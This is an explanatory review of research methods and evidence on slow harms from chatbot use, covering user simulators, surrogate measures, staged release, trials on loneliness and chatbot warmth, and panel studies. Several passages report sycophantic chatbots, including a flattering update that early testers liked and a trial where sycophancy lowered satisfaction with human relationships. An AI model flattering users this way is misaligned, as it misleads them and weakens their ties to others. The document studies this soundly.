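Simulated users are easier for a chatbot to deal with than real people are. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real people wrote about 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, trained on real users' messages, wrote 90. Overall, the simulated users revealed more about themselves, expressed more joy and gave far more positive feedback, so a chatbot tested on them may look better than it is.

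*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults by having 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks that evaluators normally give to a simulator. The 31 simulators tested tended to supply all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The human customers were also playing a role, so the simulators could differ even more from real customers.

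These faults could bias estimates of slow harm in either direction. A simulated user who never gets annoyed will keep talking to a chatbot that a real person would have abandoned, which exaggerates the harm. One who always explains the situation fully gives the chatbot fewer chances to misunderstand, which hides some of the harm.

Some findings hold up when evaluators change the model that simulates the user. In *FIGS*, the sycophancy rates barely changed when the much stronger GPT-6 Astra played the user. On a second set of scenarios, though, assistants failed far more often with stronger simulators. Even simulators that produce the same results may differ from real people in the same ways.

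Mitchell and colleagues report that most simulators cover only a few sessions and that longer runs tend to become unrealistic. Because observing a real class for a long time is difficult, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulates one in which students chat, quarrel, ask friends or a chatbot for advice, and make up. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the students treat each other. They can use the simulation to work out what would happen if people behaved that way, and to get ideas about what to look for in a real classroom. Li and colleagues note that simulated distress, trust or dependence does not establish that these outcomes occur in people.

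### Short trials as a guide to later outcomes

A trial with real people avoids these problems, but it has to be short enough to finish before release. Its value for detecting slow harm depends on whether early results predict later ones. A surrogate is a short-term measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome, such as a test in week four in place of an exam at the end of the year. A surrogate index combines several such measurements into one prediction.

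A surrogate is valid only if the treatment tells researchers nothing more about the later outcome once they know the surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes this condition, which Prentice proposed in 1989, as

A ⫫ Y | S, X

where A is the treatment (AI or no AI), Y the later outcome, S the short-term measurements and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". In other words, two similar pupils with the same result in week four should have the same expected exam result, even if only one of them used AI.

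Suppose each extra point on a week-four test has normally gone with an extra half point on the year-end exam. An AI tutor raises week-four scores by 2 points, so researchers predict a gain of 1 point on the exam. But the tutor also leads pupils to practise less on their own, which doesn't affect the week-four test but lowers their exam scores by 3 points. The overall result is a loss of 2 points. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. If the researchers had also measured independent practice in week four, they might have predicted the loss. In the Chinese county, homework marks would have been a misleading surrogate, because they rose while exam scores fell.

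Researchers usually use older data to learn how early results relate to late ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that the same relationship must hold in the new trial, a further requirement called comparability. Records from before chatbots may be a poor guide. For example, a good essay in the autumn is now a weaker sign that a pupil can write than it used to be.

Online platforms have the most experience with surrogates, which are short-term measures used to predict long-term results, because they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought short-term effects rarely change sign later. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data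 would have agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The size of an effect is less stable. A feature at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run, while some effects of extra advertising on the music service Pandora more than doubled between two months and a year.

Surrogates can sometimes estimate long-term effects very well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index estimated an effect on 18-month revenue. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those the researchers later obtained by waiting.

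The exceptions are more worrying for anyone studying slow harm. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed people worse results, they at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In both cases the early rise in activity was misleading. These studies also measured product use, which companies record automatically. Sigerson and colleagues offer no comparable evidence on whether early measurements predict later skill or trust between people.

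Continued use also makes it harder to predict long-term effects from a short trial. Someone who keeps using an assistant after a four-week trial is still receiving the treatment, and its effects in month six may not pass through anything researchers measured in month one. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a digital service breaks the classical condition for such predictions for this reason. Prediction is sometimes still possible with extra assumptions, for instance that each month's change depends only on the person's current state.

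They also conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and that a surrogate that works for one kind of change may be misleading for another. A developer would learn much more from a short trial of an AI tutor if earlier year-long trials had shown which week-four measurements predict results on the exam. Even then, the developer should not train the tutor to improve those measurements, because they could then stop predicting exam results.

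### Staged release and the objection from delay

A company can release a product to a few users first, instead of relying on a trial, and expand the release only if no problem appears. This tests the product with real users in real settings, but the company still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small number of users, and the results looked good because those users seemed to like it. Measuring whether people feel pleased is unlikely to reveal excessive flattery.

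The early stage may also be too short. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical platform experiment lasts between three days and three months. In the weekly model, three weeks were hardly enough to tell an effect that levels off from one that keeps growing. And a small early group cannot reveal the effects of mass adoption. A teacher with one pupil who uses a new assistant has little reason to change how she sets homework. (Companies can also withhold a product from some users after general release, but this is a form of monitoring, not of testing before release.)

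Li and colleagues regard cost and delay as the main objection to requiring longer studies. Delay keeps people from benefits such as the better learning that Contractor and Reyes found among students with access to AI. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that postpones a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. They also note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, so a company might replace a model before a year-long trial of it ended.

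Li and colleagues reply that the evidence should match what the company claims for the product and how the product could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one limited task would need much less study than a personal adviser that people consult every day and that remembers what they say. They do not ask a company to prove that every long-term harm is impossible. Companies could also introduce safeguards that are easy to reverse while stronger evidence develops.

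This answer is reasonable for products with a clear purpose but harder to apply to general assistants, because the same chatbot may correct one person's grammar and be another's closest confidant. A company could also avoid the stricter standard by claiming less for its product, even if it knew many people used it for companionship. Requiring evidence on plausible harms as well as on the company's claims would partly prevent this.

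Not every new model would need a new long study. If a trial showed that pupils lost skill because they stopped practising, the finding would probably apply to any later model that can write their essays, but a finding about one model's flattering tone might be out of date after the next update.

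## What do randomised trials lasting weeks find?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several randomised trials in which people used a chatbot, or gave one up, for between five days and four weeks. Most concern loneliness and relationships. In some, researchers gave people a chatbot, which shows the effect of starting to use one. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead pay existing users to stop for a time, which shows the effect of giving up an established habit.

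The effect of stopping chatbot use isn't necessarily the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone given a chatbot for a trial hasn't yet changed their habits around it, whereas someone who has used one for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help. A deactivation experiment can detect such changes only if they reverse before it ends. A skill that faded over two years probably won't return in two weeks, so people who stopped and people who continued would get similar scores, and the loss would go undetected.

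The first days without a familiar tool may also be unusual. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users in South Korea kept diaries while going without language models for four working days. The study can describe the disruption, but it cannot estimate an effect because it had no comparison group.

### How many people does a trial need?

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two equal groups measured once, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave a rule of thumb:

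people per group = 16 / (effect size in SD)²

To detect an effect of d standard deviations (SD), a trial needs about 16/d² people per group. That is 100 people per group for an effect of 0.4 SD, 1,600 for 0.1 SD and 40,000 for 0.02 SD. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

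A trial that is too small will usually miss a real effect. If it does find one, it tends to exaggerate it. Estimates from small samples vary widely, as simulations in *How big a sample do I need?* illustrate, and only the largest reach significance. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 SD and each group has 100 people. The standard error is √(2/100), or 0.14 SD, so an estimate has to exceed 0.28 SD to be significant. Only about one trial in nine would get a significant result. The significant estimates in the right direction would average 0.34 SD, more than three times the true effect, and a few significant estimates would be in the wrong direction. With 1,600 people per group, the significant estimates would average 0.11 SD.

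### Giving people a chatbot

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for about five minutes a day. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four. (In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues had reported some effects of the conditions.)

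Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all makes a difference. It was also too small to rule out modest differences between the conditions. With about 327 people per voice or text condition, a single comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 SD or larger.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot people got but not how long they used it, so the comparison between heavy and light users is as open to confounding as an ordinary survey, although many readers have taken it as evidence of harm. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not remove this problem, because the break-up came later. To find out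 whether heavier use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, such as five minutes a day for some people and an hour for others.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as a control, playing word games. The 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average and provided time-stamped screenshots as proof. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not at the end.

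This null result is weak evidence that companion chatbots are harmless. With groups of 78 and 77 people, an effect had to be at least about 0.45 SD for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and an effect that size would be large for three weeks of short chats.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more humanlike. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot that way, so the same people may just give warmer answers to both kinds of question. On the separate scale of social health, seeing the chatbot as humanlike made no detectable difference.

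Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot's effect on loneliness with a person's in a 2026 trial in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. They assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, according to the University of British Columbia's release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and students' mood improved after a chat with Sam, but the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

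The students may have benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, since they showed more empathy to a human partner than to Sam. But the human partners had an advantage, because the pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Petrova adds that most participants were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. With roughly 100 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from Sam, and it may have overstated the benefit of a human partner. There was no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. But the results suggest that people could miss out on some benefit if they talk to a chatbot when they would otherwise have talked to someone else.

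### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the same language model by adjusting its internal activations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and talked as if it had a life of its own. For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

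After the month, people who had used the warmer versions were no better or worse off emotionally than those who had used the colder ones (difference 0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These null results are much more informative than those from the small trials because the intervals rule out all but very small harms from a month of warmth at this dose. They don't show how using a cold chatbot compares with using none.

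People were also randomly assigned to talk about either their emotional lives or politics. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. This might mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did some good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues looked at a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. People who had discussed politics all month were better off than this group, and those who had discussed emotional topics were about the same. But people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so this comparison is only suggestive.

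The warmer versions did increase attachment. Participants who used them rated their sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Their interest in future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher. A month after a single warm conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth.

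Kirk and colleagues interpret the combination of growing attachment and fading appeal as a separation of wanting from liking, which also occurs in addiction. The evidence for growing attachment is less clear, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and may reflect the end of the study more than a steady build-up. The researchers report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would do so anyway if the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between versions is more informative, with the warmer versions putting about one extra person in 23 into this group.

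In the longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues varied the chatbot's agreeableness instead of its warmth. They assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. The chatbot users did not know which version they had. They had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers picked situations in which easy approval could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

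Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people (−0.03 SD). Their satisfaction seems to have fallen because the chatbot made them feel nearly as understood as the people in their lives did. In a separate study of 1,099 people, the researchers found no evidence for a rival explanation, that a sycophantic chatbot makes people blame others for their conflicts, though they tested this after only a single conversation.

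Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Only one of their four main outcomes showed a significant effect. The usual preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was 0.19 SD smaller in the sycophantic group, a difference that appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility, on how favourably people rated themselves, or on how understood they felt by other people. The estimate for feeling understood was −0.08 SD, and its p-value of 0.295 implies a confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.07, so a drop as large as the one in satisfaction remains possible. The satisfaction finding is worth testing again in a larger trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

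In *Tailored to you*, a five-day randomised trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. The researchers concluded that feelings of closeness to the chatbot, and views of its competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Randomisation doesn't support this conclusion, because only personalisation differed between the groups. The changes that all the groups shared could also come from answering the same questions five times.

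### Taking ChatGPT away

Most people use general assistants more for work and information than for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether this kind of use also affects people's social lives. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84% used it mostly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

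Between May and July 2026, the researchers assigned 306 of these users to avoid all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered questions about loneliness before the experiment, four times during the two weeks, and again two weeks later.

During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The 14-day group also reported more social support (by 0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person meetings (by 0.18 SD). In daily surveys, they reported more social interactions, and the gap widened over time. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, but it was not statistically significant over the whole period. Working time, emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

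In 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group, people mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, while 42.3% described little or no change in social life. An exploratory analysis suggested that more time with others and greater satisfaction with it in the first week partly explained the later fall in loneliness. But the researchers did not randomly assign the socialising, and people who were already becoming less lonely may have gone out more.

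Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD (p = 0.016). It also reported greater feelings of competence and autonomy, by 0.18 SD each, though neither had differed significantly at the end of the 14 days. The loneliness estimate was larger than at the end of the 14 days, but this doesn't show that the effect grew after people could use AI again, because the implied confidence intervals (about 0.01 to 0.19 SD at the end of the 14 days and 0.03 to 0.30 SD two weeks later) largely overlap and the later estimate is based on fewer people.

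The effect was stronger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. This fits the idea that people gradually come to ask AI instead of each other, so that years of use matter more than daily minutes. But the trial did not randomise when people opened their accounts. Early users may differ from later ones in age, occupation or personality, and any of these could affect how someone responds to two weeks without AI.

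### How far can the deactivation result be trusted?

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users and admitted only those who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on an assistant for work or emotional support might refuse that offer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people most attached to AI, for whom the effect could be larger, smaller or the opposite.

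Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for one day or for 14, and they reported their own loneliness, so those who expected a break from technology to help may have answered accordingly. The control group's day without AI was meant to reduce this problem by letting both groups think of themselves as taking a break, but giving up AI for two weeks is a much more noticeable sacrifice. People in the 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group. However, emotional state did not improve, as it should have if expectations or money had made people's answers more positive in general.

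At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending considerably less time using AI than the other group, by 0.43 SD. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference, which is another reason for caution about self-reports. However, these records vary a lot and cover fewer people, so they may have missed a real change.

At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the survey but only 74.3% of the one-day group did, probably in part because the groups were paid differently. If the extra people who left the one-day group had ended up 0.5 SD less lonely than those who stayed, including them would have lowered that group's average loneliness by about 0.07 SD and removed most of the effect. There is no evidence that this happened, and Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those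 who left. But this weighting can correct only for characteristics they recorded.

Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, including 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the other group. The evidence that the effect lasts is therefore more vulnerable to bias from dropout than the evidence that it occurred.

The main result would also have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance if the researchers had corrected for testing two hypotheses, one about loneliness and one about emotional state. At the follow-up they did apply a correction, and the result for loneliness was just significant. A modest fall in loneliness is still the best reading of the data, especially since people also reported meeting others more. But a second, larger trial is needed before anyone can treat 0.10 SD as reliable.

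### What repeated surveys add, and why three weeks are too short

By Lehr's rule, a trial would need 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, about five times as many as Zhao and colleagues had. They had planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. They still found a significant effect, partly because they surveyed the same people repeatedly.

A survey before the trial helps because it accounts for differences that already existed. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed shrinks to 1 − r² of what it was. With a correlation of 0.7, 1,600 becomes about 820. Averaging several later surveys helps further, because people's good and bad days partly cancel out. With four later surveys, and a correlation of r between any two surveys, the fraction is

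(1 + 3r)/4 − r²

which is 0.285 when r is 0.7. The number needed then falls to about 460 per group.

In the deactivation experiment, repeated surveys and adjustments for background characteristics made the estimate about as precise as a single survey of three times as many people would have. The effect of 0.099 SD had a p-value of 0.028, which implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD. A single survey of the same two groups would have had a standard error of 0.080 SD.

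Even with that precision, an estimate had to exceed 0.088 SD to be statistically significant, and the reported figure is barely above this. A trial this precise would detect a true effect of 0.1 SD only about 60% of the time. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about one such trial in five would still find a significant reduction, and its estimate would be at least 75% too large.

Averaging surveys works best when the effect is roughly constant. If it is growing, the average mixes smaller early effects with the later one, and says nothing about the growth. Yet growth is what separates the cases in the weekly model, where the effect after three weeks was 0.054 SD with 10% decay and 0.061 SD with reinforcement 2 points above decay. To tell these apart, a trial would have to detect a difference of 0.007 SD:

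15.7 / 0.007² ≈ 320,000 people per group

A survey beforehand that had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome would reduce this to about 163,000 people, still more than 50 times the size of the largest trial here.

Making a trial longer helps far more than adding people. After eight weeks the two effects would differ by 0.058 SD, and it would take about 4,700 people per group to distinguish them. After a year they would be 0.20 and 1.80 SD, and fewer than ten people per group would be enough in principle. It is difficult, though, to find people who will let random assignment decide whether they use AI for a year and who will then keep to it.

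## What can following the same people for months or years establish?

A panel study questions or tests the same people several times while they live as they choose. Many people who would refuse random assignment will still answer questions about their AI use every few months. A panel study can run much longer than a trial, but the researchers don't control who uses AI or how much.

A survey taken at one time can show only which things are correlated. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications on people's reliance on chatbots and attachment to them. The evidence came mainly from such surveys, and none of the 22 empirical studies of causes, correlates or outcomes supported a firm causal claim. A null result from such a survey is also ambiguous. In *The heterogeneous effects of AI companionship*, Liu,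 Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. The chatbots may have had no effect, or lonelier people may have used them more and become less lonely as a result, so that the two tendencies cancelled out.

A panel asks the same people questions repeatedly, so researchers can see who became lonelier and whether this happened before or after their chatbot use changed. Most panels on AI so far concern loneliness and well-being, although the exam records from the Chinese county also follow the same pupils over time.

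### Does use predict loneliness, or loneliness use?

The usual way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × use last time + everything else

use now = c × use last time + d × loneliness last time + everything else

In symbols, with L for loneliness, U for use and t for the survey (called a wave), both measured relative to their averages:

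L(t) = a × L(t−1) + b × U(t−1) + e(t)

U(t) = c × U(t−1) + d × L(t−1) + f(t)

The numbers a and c show how much people stay the same from one time to the next. b shows whether, among people who were equally lonely last time, the heavier chatbot users are lonelier now. d shows whether, among people who used chatbots equally last time, the lonelier ones use them more now. These patterns don't necessarily mean that chatbot use affects loneliness or that loneliness affects chatbot use.

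An invented example shows how this reading can go wrong. Ann is shy, usually scores 6 out of 10 for loneliness, and chats with an AI for 6 hours a week. Ben is outgoing, usually scores 4, and chats for 4 hours. The first survey happens to reach Ann in a good month and Ben in a bad one.

| | Usual loneliness | Loneliness, wave 1 | Weekly use, wave 1 | Loneliness, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 6 hours | 6 |
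| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 hours | 4 |

Both users score 5 for loneliness in the first wave, so the model treats them as equally lonely. By the second wave both have returned to their normal levels, which are 2 points higher for the heavier user. Each extra hour of use therefore seems to add a point, even though the chatbot had no effect.

The same thing can happen in a large sample. Suppose that loneliness and use don't affect each other. Half of the variation in each comes from people's usual levels, which have a correlation of 0.5, and the other half is random ups and downs. However many people took part, the cross-lagged model would still give a b of 0.13 SD of loneliness for each SD of use, and a d of 0.13 as well. Two things that only tend to occur in the same people would seem to increase each other.

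### Comparing people with themselves

In a 2015 critique of the cross-lagged model, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a version that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person. It first splits each score into three parts:

score = average of everyone in that wave + the person's usual distance from the average + the person's deviation in that wave

L(i,t) = m(t) + p(i) + l(i,t)

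Here i stands for the person. The model splits use in the same way, with u for the deviation, and then applies the cross-lagged equations to the deviations alone:

l(i,t) = a* × l(i,t−1) + b* × u(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

A second equation does the same for use. The number b* shows whether people are lonelier than usual after a period of using chatbots more than usual. Ann and Ben both used the chatbot exactly as much as usual, so u is zero for both, and there is no extra use in the model to explain the change.

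This version needs at least three waves, because two are too few to tell a person's usual level from a passing deviation. It removes only those differences between people that stay constant. If someone loses a job in March, chats more in April and is lonely in August, b* can still make the chatting look like the cause of the loneliness, even if the job loss caused both.

The within-person model is good at detecting the effects of changes in use over months, but it can filter out the effects of a steady habit, which a study of accumulative harm is meant to find. Suppose someone has talked to a chatbot for ten hours a week for three years and has gradually become lonelier. Because their use stays steady, they contribute almost nothing to b*, and the model treats any loneliness that built up before the first survey as part of their personality.

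### A year with 2,149 adults

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports on the largest of these panels on companionship. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. The researchers surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. In each survey, the researchers asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all.

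People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People who increased their use also tended to report feeling more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that changes in use had a "small effect" on later isolation, and that isolation had an effect of similar size on later use.

The measure of emotional isolation was a single question. Only one of the two findings held with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

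Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the two measures capture different things. Feelings of isolation come and go, but people's sense of how connected they are to others is part of a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. If Dunn is right, the harm might be limited to passing feelings, or it might take several years to affect people's self-image.

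The disagreement could also be partly chance. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even though the two are almost equal, so researchers have to test the difference itself to show that the measures behave differently. As a rough guide, a sample of 979 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09 between two measurements, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect on social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

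The evidence is stronger that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, because that result appeared with both measures. So when a one-time survey finds that heavy users are lonely, their loneliness may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

Folk and Dunn describe changes in chatbot use that predict changes in isolation, which comes closer to showing what happens within a person than comparing heavy and light users does. But some other change in people's lives could explain the link. The researchers asked about several such changes, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Break-ups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. A conflict at work or a spell of depression still might, which is why Folk cautioned against calling the result a "spiral".

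### A semester with Chinese vocational students

A shorter panel study provides partly contrary evidence. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had recently used an AI chat tool. Of the 1,500 valid participants in the first wave, 1,200 completed all three.

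Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second wave were less lonely in the third, by 0.17 SD for each SD of support, or just under one point on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second waves, the link was only 0.04 SD and not statistically significant. But students who felt more supported were also more anxious about social situations in the following wave (0.16 SD in both intervals), and more anxious students were lonelier in the wave after that. Through anxiety, support was indirectly linked to 0.038 SD more loneliness, less than a quarter of the direct 0.17 SD link to less loneliness.

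The apparent benefit also depended on how much support students had from family and friends. Among those with plenty, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted 0.29 SD less loneliness. Among those with little, the figure was 0.02 SD and not significant. These students, who most needed company, showed no clear benefit or direct harm.

Hu tried to fit a within-person model, but the calculation did not reach a stable solution. The results therefore come from the ordinary cross-lagged model, which showed links of 0.13 SD in the invented example above even though there was no effect. Hu added a path from each measure's first wave to its third, which absorbs some of the stable differences between people, but only after the original model fitted the data poorly.

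The main estimate also depends on what Hu adjusts for, rising from 0.09 SD with few adjustments to 0.17 SD with the full set, which includes depressive symptoms. The figures for those symptoms are hard to reconcile, because the average and the spread barely changed between the second and third waves, yet the share of students above a screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Hu also recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so the results are probably less certain than their p-values suggest.

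The two panels could both be right, because Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots socially, while Hu measured how supported students felt. A person can chat for hours and feel no better, and Hu's model did not include the time students spent with chatbots. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes further evidence of benefit in China, from an intervention in which severely lonely students became less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to Replika.

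The gap between surveys also affects what a panel can detect. If an effect fades by 16% a week, as opinions did in one of Velez and colleagues' experiments, a quarter of it remains after eight weeks but only about 5% after four months. A change in loneliness may fade faster or more slowly than a change in opinion, but a panel can miss a real effect if its surveys are too far apart, and may pick up effects that soon disappear if they are close together.

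### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later confided in them more.

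Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later use (the coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04, none significant). They did find an indirect link, because heavy early users tended to be heavy later users, and heavy later users had lower well-being. They interpret this as evidence that sustained use lowers well-being, partly by replacing time with other people.

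But the second half of this link compares answers from the same survey, so it is no better than a single survey at showing which came first. Unhappy people may have turned to the chatbots. The same problem applies to time spent with other people, which the researchers measured only at follow-up. A third wave would have let them test whether use in the second predicted well-being in the third. The indirect links were also very small, between −0.02 and −0.03.

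### A pilot study of problem-solving

Panels could also show whether skills fade. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. In the third wave, participants got 95.2% of answers right on the easiest of four mathematical problems and 47.8% on the hardest.

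This fall runs from easy to hard problems within one wave, not from earlier to later waves, so it does not show a loss of skill. Participants could also consult ChatGPT, so the scores do not show what they could do alone. The group changed between waves, which had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined late. Part of the rise in daily use may therefore reflect who happened to answer. The researchers had no comparison group, ran no statistical tests and call the study exploratory.

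The numbers are also fragile. An earlier account of the third wave, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), reports that 13.0% of participants (3 of 23) answered the hardest problem correctly, while the later paper reports 47.8% (11 of 23).

### People who leave and answers that change

Attrition, the loss of participants between the start and the end of a study, distorts results most when it depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot heavily, and half become lonelier by 1 point while half stay the same, so the average increase is 0.5 points. If 80% of those who stayed the same answer the last survey but only 40% of those who became lonelier do, the researchers will measure an average increase of 0.33 points and underestimate the harm by a third.

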